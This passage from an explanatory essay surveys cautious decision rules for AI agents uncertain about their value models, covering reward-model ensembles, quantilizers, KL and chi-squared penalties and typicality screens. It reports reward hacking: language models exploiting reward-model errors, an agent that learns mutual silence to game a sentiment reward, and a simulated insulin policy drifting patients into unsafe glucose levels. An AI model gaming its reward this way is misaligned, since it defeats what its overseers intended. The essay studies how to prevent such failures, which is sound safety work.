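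The method was tested in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot travels to a target. The designer wants the robot to arrive quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so she doesn't think to penalise lava, but the test map is 5% lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour on the training map, so the agent gives substantial probability to both.

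Averaging the reward functions would discard this information, because the agent would plan as if it had only their mean. The agent instead samples several functions and chooses the route with the best worst-case score. When the robot's sensors identified each terrain directly, this worst-case planning reliably kept it off the lava, while a robot that optimized the written function as given would drive across it. Worst-case planning also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since it could label lava as a target.

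Taking the worst case separately for each square worked much better than taking it for the whole route. For a whole route, a single sampled function had to represent the worst case for every terrain at once. Taking the worst case for each square is more pessimistic because it can combine the worst values from several functions, even if no single function contains them all.

The robot avoids lava because lava is new to it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They add that the method can work well only if some function in the set is close to the true one, a condition that worries Demski.

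### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have since tested cautious rules on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the scores keep rising while people's actual opinion of the responses falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

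Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied this using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its judgements, using the same data but different random seeds. In some tests they reversed 25% of the judgements to imitate disagreement between human raters. They compared combining the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

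In one set of tests, the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. When the judgements were noisy, selecting by the mean eventually produced responses that the large model scored lower, but neither cautious rule did. Ensembles improved the final score over the average single reward model by up to about 75% with noise and up to about 30% without it.

The other tests trained the language model by reinforcement learning. When the judgements were noisy, training on the mean increased the variance between the five reward models by a factor of about 2.5, as one would expect if the language model was finding responses that some of them overrated. With the variance penalty, the increase was only about 20%. The cautious rules still needed a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

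The five reward models shared the same pretraining (the initial training on general text). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this mattered. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar examples, the 25 were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

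The agreement did not last when the reward models were used to select responses. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different responses from a set of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Disagreement increased further as the language model was trained. This is the pattern Steiner describes of close agreement on familiar cases and divergence under optimisation.

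Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and ensembles whose models differed in pretraining did better than those whose models differed only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than using the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation. Both studies support using several models, but their results differ on how well using the lowest score works.

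Work from 2025 and 2026 builds caution into training in other ways. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with either an ensemble or prompted language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when the models disagree or when human raters do. Reducing it for disagreement between raters is harder to justify if they want different things, because their disagreement is then not an error. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model.

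The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are also closely related. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the rules used in practice as approximations or limiting cases of a single expression. A standard formula with this property is the soft minimum,

−(1/*θ*) × ln(average of e^(−*θ* × score)),

where *θ* sets the degree of caution. When *θ* is small, the result is close to the mean minus *θ*/2 times the variance. As *θ* grows, it approaches the lowest score. For the strange meal, any *θ* above about 0.021 gives a result below 7, so even mild caution is enough to reject it.

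More caution is not always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model closer to its starting point while it learns from existing data can lead it to exploit the reward model's errors more when it later trains on its own new responses. This happened when the later training reached unfamiliar responses. Many researchers assume that such conservative initial training improves a language model's behavior in later training.

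### When every model makes the same mistake

Spread can reveal only the errors that the models do not share. Each model's error is the sum *s* + *e*ᵢ, where *s* is common to all the models and *e*ᵢ is specific to model *i*. Averaging many models tends to cancel the individual errors but leaves *s* unchanged. Subtracting one model's error from another's removes *s*, so the standard deviation is the same whether the shared error is 0 or 1,000. If all ten models rated the strange meal 1,000 because they were trained on the same misleading review, every cautious rule would select it.

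Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in ensembles of reward models. Language models wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for summary quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. The ensembles did not prevent these errors because all their members rewarded them. Different pretraining seeds made the members more diverse, but they were all trained on the same preference data.

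*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that models trained with related data, architectures and preference judgements can share the errors that optimisation finds. It also cites a result by Chen that correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three models each fail half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independent models would. All three might never fail together, or they might do so a quarter of the time, and comparing pairs cannot distinguish these cases. Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a new human judgement or a measure, computed without any value model, of how unusual the action is.

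### Paralysis, vetoes and the neutral default

A cautious agent may end up doing nothing. Smith and colleagues point out that with dozens of objectives, almost every action will score badly on at least one, so an agent that compares actions by their lowest scores will usually prefer inaction. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of rating an action below inaction. With 20 models, about 12% of actions would pass every model, and with 50, only about 0.5%. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a human whenever its cautious rule excludes the action that averaging would choose and no other usable plan remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also want the agent to ask its designer questions.

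Waiting for an answer works only if the agent has a safe option in the meantime. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* objects that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people will want advanced AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner would trust a well-designed agent to examine strange situations and avoid them, but this does not help an agent that has no familiar alternative.

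The lowest-score rule also lets the most pessimistic model rule out an action by itself, which is the source of maximin's fanaticism. If nine models rate a new dish 9 and the tenth rates it 6, the agent orders the ordinary meal, which scores 7, no matter how much credence it gives the tenth model. Averaging the lowest fifth of the scores gives the new dish (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5, so the agent orders it. This softer rule takes account of credence, but a low enough score from the tenth model would still make the agent reject the new dish.

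The amount of caution a soft maximin produces depends on the units of the scores it combines. Smith and colleagues tested their functions in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to deliver bottles without breaking any, with one score rewarding deliveries and another penalising breakages. Over 5,000 training episodes, their preferred function averaged 5.57 on their benchmark, against 2.55 for an earlier method with a fixed safety threshold. When they multiplied the breakage scores by 100, the averages fell to −4.33 and −0.21 respectively. All the methods eventually learned the task about equally well, so the differences came from how many mistakes they made while learning.

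The choice of a neutral default can matter even more, because the cautious rules, unlike averages, depend on where each model's zero point lies. Suppose the agent measures each meal by how much better it is than the meal the waiter will bring if nobody orders. If the ordinary meal is the default, it scores 0 on every model, while the strange meal scores −5 on nine models and 993 on the tenth. An agent that goes by the lowest score therefore keeps the ordinary meal. If the strange meal is the default, the ordinary meal scores 5 on nine models and −993 on the tenth, so the agent keeps the strange meal. Subtracting a standard deviation also leads the agent to keep whichever meal is the default.

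Reward models also lack a common zero point. Human comparisons between responses to the same prompt reveal only differences in score, so each model can add its own arbitrary constant for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues note that taking the minimum or median score across models is meaningless if these constants differ, and they trained their models to keep the scores in each pair centred near zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines for their robot. When the starting position had a value of zero under every reward function, the robot tended to stay there if it was very uncertain. Setting the average value of its behaviour on the training map to zero worked best, probably because the test map was so similar. The researchers expect the right baseline to vary by situation.

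## Screening actions for how typical they are

Even if all ten models overrate the strange meal for the same reason, the agent can notice that hardly anybody orders it. A typicality screen uses this kind of information to remove unusual actions, whatever score the value models give them.

### Three measures of typicality

An action can be unusual because few people take it. To measure this, the agent needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as ordinary people, would take each action. An action can also be unusual because it is unlike the cases in which somebody has checked the value models against people's opinions, which is the kind that concerns Steiner. Finally, an action can be unusual because it breaks a widely held norm, such as the norm against lying.

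These measures often conflict. Driving slightly above the speed limit is common, but it breaks a rule that most drivers endorse. Donating a kidney to a stranger is rare, but most people admire it. Few pilots ever land an airliner with a failed engine, but pilots rehearse it in simulators so often that examiners know what a good landing looks like. A screen based on frequency would permit the speeding and might exclude the donation and the landing.

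How common an action is also depends on how narrowly the situation is described. Engine failures are rare, but almost every pilot who has one lands as soon as possible. The base distribution should therefore give the probability of each action in the agent's actual situation. The agent has less data for estimating these probabilities when its situation is more unusual.

### Why the most probable action may be untypical

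An agent can't screen for typical actions just by keeping the most probable ones. Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times, with a 90% chance of heads each time. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so together they have a probability of about 13%. About 97% of all runs contain between 84 and 96 heads, so a run of 100 heads would be unusual enough to make anyone suspect a two-headed coin.

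Information theory deals with this by comparing a sequence's surprise, defined as −log₂ of its probability, with the average surprise. A sequence is typical if the two are close. The average for this coin is about 47 bits, but the run of 100 heads has a surprise of only 15 bits, so it is too predictable to be typical.

The same is true of human actions. Almost any useful email has an extremely improbable exact wording, and a blank email may be more probable than any useful one. A screen that compared the probabilities of exact wordings would keep the blank email. The agent can instead compare an action's surprise with the average surprise, or it can group actions into kinds, such as "asks a colleague for a report", and screen the kinds. If it groups them, somebody has to decide which differences matter, much as users of the Borda count have to decide when two options are near-duplicates.

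### How a quantilizer works

The best-known rule that uses a base distribution is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top few percent.

The agent sorts the actions from the highest score to the lowest, then works down the list, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches a chosen fraction *q*. It draws one action from this group, and each action's chance is its base probability divided by *q*. The table applies the rule to the meal example with *q* = 0.1. The ratings are averages across the ten models, and the shares and the two middle dishes are additions to Steiner's example.

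| Dish | Share of diners who order it | Average rating | Chance that the quantilizer orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange meal | 0.01% | 101.8 | 0.1% |
| Risotto | 3.99% | 9 | 39.9% |
| Fish stew | 12% | 8 | 60% |
| Ordinary meal | 84% | 7 | 0% |

The first two dishes account for 4% of orders, so only half of the stew's share counts, supplying the other 6%. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

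An agent that maximised the models' average rating would order the strange meal every time, while the quantilizer orders it about once in 1,000 meals. The quantilizer's expected rating is still higher than an ordinary diner's, at about 8.5 compared with 7.2.

MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Suppose somebody asks an AI system to reduce cancer rates, and its scoring doesn't penalise a plan that makes people die of another illness first. A maximiser might adopt that plan, but a quantilizer is unlikely to because people almost never do such things.

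The rule also improves on satisficing, which means accepting any action whose score is good enough. A satisficer might build a powerful maximiser and delegate the work to it, because that would usually score well enough. A quantilizer will rarely do this as long as such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That condition matters because a search through a rich set of actions may find other optimisers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that people often solve a problem by finding something that can itself search for a solution. If ordinary people delegate many of their tasks to software agents, a base distribution that copies them will include delegation too.

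### The guarantee

Suppose each action *a* has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), zero or more, that the scores leave out. Write *γ*(*a*) for its base probability. The quantilizer never takes an action with a probability above *γ*(*a*)/*q*, so its expected hidden cost is at most

Σ (*γ*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of drawing from the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the ordinary cost when *q* is 10%, and at most 100 times when *q* is 1%. If 1 ordinary act in 10,000 is disastrous and *q* is 1%, the probability of disaster is at most 1 in 100, even if nobody knows which acts are disastrous.

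The guarantee depends on choosing at random. Suppose the top 1% consists of 1,000 equally likely actions, ten of them disastrous. The quantilizer takes a disastrous action 1% of the time. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, or always the 500th, is certain to cause disaster if that action is one of the ten, even though people take it only once in 100,000 cases.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) derive a similar bound for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states of its environment. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but up to five of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. An agent that divides its time evenly among the 100 gets an average true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, while an agent that goes to the state with the highest signal might get nothing. The bound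 is much weaker when the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between high-reward states.

According to MIRI, quantilization is also optimal among the strategies that limit harm in this way. Suppose the agent knows the average hidden harm of ordinary actions but not how that harm is distributed. If it takes any action with more than 1/*q* times its base probability, all of the harm might lie in that action and the bound would fail, so it must stay within that limit for every action. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within the limit by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as allowed, until the probabilities add up to 1.

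The guarantee is useful only under two conditions. First, hidden costs must not be negative, which means that no ordinary action can have hidden benefits that offset the harm of other actions. Suppose half of ordinary actions do one unit of unscored good and the other half do one unit of unscored harm. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound for the top tenth is ten times zero, which is also zero, but the top tenth might consist entirely of harmful actions. Second, disasters must be rarer than *q* in the base distribution. Otherwise, the bound on their probability is 1 or more and gives no information.

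### Cutting off the highest scores

Someone who has no idea where the harm lies should let the agent keep the highest-scoring actions, even though a rating of 101.8 on a ten-point scale looks like an error, because discarding them raises the bound. Suppose the agent removes a top slice with a total base probability of *r* and draws from the rest of the top *q*. The chance of each remaining action is then its base probability divided by *q* − *r*, and the bound rises from 1/*q* to 1/(*q* − *r*). With *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01, it rises from 10 to about 11.1.

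The cut helps if the highest-scoring actions account for a disproportionate share of the hidden harm. Let *H* be the hidden harm in the top *q*, weighted by base probability, and *h* the part of it in the slice. The cut changes the expected harm from *H*/*q* to (*H* − *h*)/(*q* − *r*), which is lower if *h*/*H* is greater than *r*/*q*. With the numbers above, the slice must contain more than a tenth of the harm in the top tenth. The cut is easier to justify for the strange meal, because a slice of only 0.01% removes it completely and raises the bound from 10 to 10.01.

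Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when high scores are likely to result from error. They treat each score as the sum of an action's true value and an independent error, and consider an agent that picks at random among actions whose scores exceed a threshold. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* increases. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the chosen actions back to what it was before any selection. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit.

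For example, suppose that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that 1 action in 1,000, regardless of its value, has a score inflated by 100 points. With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer draws mostly good actions, and the average true value is about 9.5. With *q* = 0.001, it draws only inflated actions, whose average true value is 5, the same as in the base distribution. Making *q* too small therefore selects for errors in the scores instead of better actions. Cutting off the top 0.1% would remove the inflated actions if the agent knew where they began.

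### Ordinary steps, extraordinary plans

The 1/*q* guarantee covers a single draw. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 steps separately with *q* = 0.1, each step can multiply a plan's probability by 10, so the factor for the whole plan can reach 10^20. To keep the whole plan's factor at 10, the agent would need a *q* of about 0.89 at each step, which lets it discard only the worst-scoring 11% of its options. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games.

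An agent that screens each action separately can miss an atypical sequence. Heads is the more likely result of each flip of the biased coin, so an agent that screens one flip at a time never rejects 100 heads in a row. Similarly, buying $1,000 of a company's shares is unremarkable, but an agent that keeps doing it may end up controlling the company.

The agent could apply the screen to whole plans instead. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) suggests that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, a program trained to produce new examples of some kind of data. A simple approximation is to draw *n* plans from such a model and take the best one. Each draw produces a given plan with its base probability, so the plan's chance of being the final choice is at most *n* times that. Coste and colleagues selected the best of 12,500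 responses, so a given response could be up to 12,500 times as likely to be chosen as it was to be produced in a single draw.

But most long plans are unique, so the agent must rely on a generative model's estimates for plans that nobody has carried out. *Quantilization* (2024), a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

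### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from the reward instead of quantilizing. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual penalty in RLHF, the training method that uses human comparisons, is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy *π* from the base policy *γ*:

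KL = Σ *π*(*a*) × ln(*π*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*)).

The divergence, measured in nats, is the average, under the new policy, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each action's probability has changed. For a quantilizer, no factor exceeds 1/*q*, so the divergence is at most ln(1/*q*), or 2.3 nats for *q* = 0.1.

KL divergence can be low even when one of the factors is large. Suppose a new policy raises one action's probability from one in a million to 1% and keeps the other actions in their old proportions. The table also includes the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, a common measure that averages the factors themselves and subtracts 1.

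| Measure | Value for this change |
|---|---|
| Largest factor | 10,000 |
| χ² divergence | about 100 |
| KL divergence | about 0.08 |

A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 0.08 could not raise any action's probability by more than about 9%, but another policy with the same divergence can make a rare disaster 10,000 times more likely.

Kwa and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this gap when rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above *t* under the base policy is 1/*t*², for any *t* above 1. The agent could make rewards above 1,000 occur once in 1,000 cases instead of once in a million. Such rewards average 2,000, so this adds about 2 to the average reward, with a penalty of about 0.006 nats. If the agent instead makes rewards above a million occur once in a million cases, rather than once in a trillion, the gain is again about 2, but the penalty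 falls to about 0.00001 nats. By choosing more extreme rewards, the agent can make the average arbitrarily high with almost no penalty.

True value may not improve at all if the extreme rewards come from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart. Weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit.

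They tested two reward models for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and 16,000 sequences generated by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although one result for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 to the average reward.

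These results suggest that the tested reward models are not vulnerable in this way. But the researchers doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and they note that heavy tails are common in real-world data, so future reward models may differ. They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward function, which would prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

### An imitator in new situations

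The base policy is often a program that has learned to predict what trusted people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to such an imitator may not keep an agent close to the people. Suppose people never take some action. The imitator cannot rule this action out, so it gives it a small probability. A policy that matches the imitator, including on this action, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

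More training does little to solve the problem. In their formal model, the imitator considers every hypothesis that a computer could run and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened. From then on, the twin predicts that people will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. No data can count against the twin until the event occurs. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the twin keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. When the event happens, the agent can act as the twin predicts for the rest of its life, diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats in total.

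As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened needs a longer description, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point out that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received a reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

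With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of its budget at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Continuing the pattern then used very little, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. Each step of the silent conversation is easy to predict, as in the run of 100 heads, but the conversation as a whole does not resemble an ordinary lesson.

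Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. Lengthening the conversation without increasing the total budget did not make the silences less frequent, and with 20 nats it made them more frequent. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model above the 20-nat agent about 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time.

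The experiment shows that a fairly tight limit on KL divergence can permit conduct that the people being imitated would avoid. It does not test the whole theory, which uses an ideal imitator that nobody can run. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the results don't show that the highest-scoring policies are usually simple, as the formal argument assumes.

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that applies the lowest-score rule to predictions. Their imitator keeps a set of sufficiently plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the other gives each action 0.5. The minimums are 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, so the imitator has a 0.2 probability of asking a person for help.

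If the true description of people's behaviour is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of people's behaviour. The imitator gives zero probability to an action that people never take, so any finite limit on the divergence rules that action out. The probability of asking for help also tends towards zero over time. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. The researchers suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible.

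### Comparing the states an agent visits

Even a perfect copy of the trusted policy doesn't stop small changes from accumulating. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a simulated agent that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. Its proxy reward, the imperfect objective it trains on, puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy at every step, but patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

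They propose comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. In this example, the comparison would detect the abnormal glucose levels. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence. In the heavy-tailed example above, making extreme rewards more frequent gives a χ² divergence of about 1 whether the threshold is 1,000 or a million. The agent can therefore no longer make the penalty disappear by choosing more extreme rewards.

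The method assumes that the proxy has some positive correlation *r* with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Automated cars that maximise average speed can do so by blocking the highway on-ramps, which leaves the other drivers waiting. The correlation fails because human drivers almost never do this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

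true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)),

where the gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375. If the divergence rises to 9 with the same proxy gain, the bound is negative, so there is no guarantee of improvement. They also show that in general, almost no penalty that compares only the actions taken in each state can provide such a guarantee.

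The table shows the median true reward, in thousands, for two of their simulations, using the best strength they found for each penalty. Higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

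Both penalties prevented the worst failures, but in the glucose simulation only the penalty based on visited states improved on the base policy. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, comparing actions and comparing visited states are equivalent. The researchers expect the difference to matter more as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work by planning for the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound is

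true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, this gives about 0.41, slightly better than 0.375. In five simulated environments, their policies had higher worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and higher and more consistent average rewards across a wide range of correlations. Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A designer can use its worst-case weights to see which errors in the proxy would do the most damage.

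The correlation gives no information about the true reward in states that the trusted policy never visits. As Liu and colleagues point out, the worst-case reward in those states can be arbitrarily low. A fully cautious agent would therefore avoid them, and the gradual penalty becomes an absolute typicality screen. The designer must also choose *r* without access to the true reward, and a lower value makes the agent more cautious.

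### When custom is wrong

A base distribution that copies ordinary people also copies their faults. In a society that accepts slavery, buying a slave passes every test of typicality, because many people do it, they approve of it when asked, and it conforms to their norms. Helping a slave escape may fail all of these tests. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because it only limits how much worse than ordinary conduct the agent's conduct can be. If half of ordinary acts are gravely wrong, then with *q* = 0.1 the upper bound on the probability of a gravely wrong act is ten times one half, or 5, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

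A quantilizer can still act differently from the average person. If 1% of people would help the slave escape and the value models score that action highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will always help. The screen prevents the agent from favouring actions that almost nobody takes, but allows it to imitate a minority whose actions the models score highly. If the models give high scores to upholding slavery, removing the screen would not correct that.

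One could also improve the base distribution by replacing ordinary people with, for example, people who have had time to reflect and hear from those affected. But deciding whose reflection counts is a moral judgement, as Baum and Slavkovik argued about choosing stakeholders for a poll.

Another reply restricts what the agent does but leaves it free to think and argue. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to be able to reach novel and controversial conclusions in ethical inquiry, but to have a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. Its reason is that a conclusion in serious conflict with values most people share is a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however persuasive it seems. This approach screens actions for conformity to norms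 through a strong default instead of a numerical cut-off. The constitution describes intentions, and Anthropic says it will use its system cards, which document individual models, to report where Claude's behaviour differs from them.

The argument for keeping to shared norms by default is strongest when unconventional conclusions are usually mistaken. Suppose an agent is right in 1 of every 100 cases where it concludes that it should break a norm. If acting on a correct conclusion does as much good as acting on a mistaken one does harm, the agent should keep to the norm. The default is harder to defend if the norm is so bad that acting on a correct conclusion would do more than 99 times as much good as acting on a mistaken one would do harm. The agent can still contribute to reform by explaining its reasons to people, but only if they listen and are able to act, and the people whom the norm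 harms may have to wait a long time.

A typical action can also be bad without being a custom of the whole society, since ordinary people commit fraud and drive drunk. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner notes that methods for keeping an agent near familiar situations do little to prevent the bad things that happen in those situations. He suggests using one method to avoid unfamiliar situations and another to avoid obviously bad outcomes. A typicality screen therefore needs value models to rank the actions that pass it.

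### When every option is unusual

Screens also have trouble with new situations, where every available action may be unfamiliar. An agent helping to contain a new disease cannot look up what people usually do about it. It may be able to describe its options more broadly, as running a clinical trial or isolating patients, which people have often done. The broader description provides data, but it can hide important differences. For example, a trial may be ordinary in form but test an unusually dangerous drug.

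The agent could instead compare its options with one another and prefer the least unusual, for example by subtracting a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. This always leaves it an action to take. But if every option is far from anything people have checked, the least unusual one may still be dangerous, and the agent can learn little from small differences in estimated probability. An absolute cut-off would reject every option in such a case, so the designer has to specify what the agent should do when no action passes.

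Either approach gives up some of the benefits of a capable agent. Steiner acknowledges that staying close to the familiar can be a serious drawback for people who want large changes. Cohen and colleagues accept that penalising inhuman behaviour may limit what a superhuman system can achieve. They hope for an agent that avoids catastrophe and still performs somewhat better than people. How much to give up depends on the decision, since a diner who refuses an unfamiliar dish misses one good meal at most, while a patient could die without an unfamiliar treatment.

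## Rejecting one verdict or the whole model

A diner who distrusts the tenth model's rating of 1,000 can ignore that rating but keep using the model for other dishes, drop the model entirely, or keep all its verdicts and lower her credence in the model.

These responses can lead to three different orders. Suppose the menu also has a soup, which scores 7.2 on nine models and 2 on the tenth. The table shows each dish's average after she rescales the remaining credences to sum to 1, with the winner in bold.

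| Response | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | **101.8** | 7 | 6.68 |
| Ignore the rating of 1,000 | 2 | **7** | 6.68 |
| Drop the tenth model | 2 | 7 | **7.2** |
| Lower the tenth model's credence from 0.1 to 0.01 | **12.97** | 7 | 7.14 |

If she ignores only the tenth model's rating of 1,000 for the strange meal, its low rating of the soup still counts, and the ordinary meal wins. If she drops the whole model, that low rating goes too, and the soup wins. If she instead lowers her credence in the model to 0.01, the strange meal still wins, because a hundredth of 1,000 is 10 points. Her credence would have to fall below about 0.0047 for another option to win.

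### Local and general errors

Whether to reject one verdict or the whole model depends on why the verdict is extreme. An error is local if it affects a model's verdicts on a few actions and leaves the others sound, and general if the same fault affects all of them. The failure of Newtonian mechanics near the speed of light, for example, is local.

A mistake about units affects all of a model's ratings. Suppose the tenth model rates dishes out of 1,000 instead of 10. Its 1,000 means 10 out of 10, and its 7 for the ordinary meal means 0.07. A diner who ignores only the 1,000 will keep the 7, which looks harmless but is also wrong. She should divide all the model's ratings by 100, after which the ordinary meal averages about 6.3 and the strange meal 2.8. If she suspected a fault affecting all the ratings but couldn't identify it, she would have to drop the model or give it less weight.

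Usually the agent sees the extreme verdict and not its cause. Suppose that 10% of models are broken, that broken models give extreme verdicts half the time, and that sound ones do so 1% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a model is broken after one extreme verdict is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059,

or about 85%. The model's other verdicts are now suspect as well, even those that look normal. But multiplying its credence by the remaining 15% only lowers it from 0.1 to about 0.015, and the diner would still order the strange meal. Lowering a credence is the natural response to doubt about a model, but it gives little protection against very large scores.

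The 85% applies to a model with no track record. If a model has given ten verdicts and only one was extreme, the probability that it is broken is about 1%, since a broken model would almost certainly have given more extreme verdicts. This assumes that a broken model is equally likely to go wrong on any action. But some faults appear only on unfamiliar actions, so a good record on ordinary dishes is weak evidence about a model's verdicts on strange ones. The reward models that agreed on familiar examples and then chose different responses had this kind of fault.

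The 1% figure may also be wrong in this case, because a sound model can fail outside its domain of validity. If sound models give extreme verdicts on unfamiliar dishes half the time, just as broken ones do, then an extreme verdict on such a dish is no evidence that the model is broken or sound, and the probability that it is broken stays at 10%. The agent should then ignore that verdict and trust the model as much as before on everything else. An extreme verdict on a familiar dish, such as a rating of 1,000 for plain toast, would be a much better reason to drop the model.

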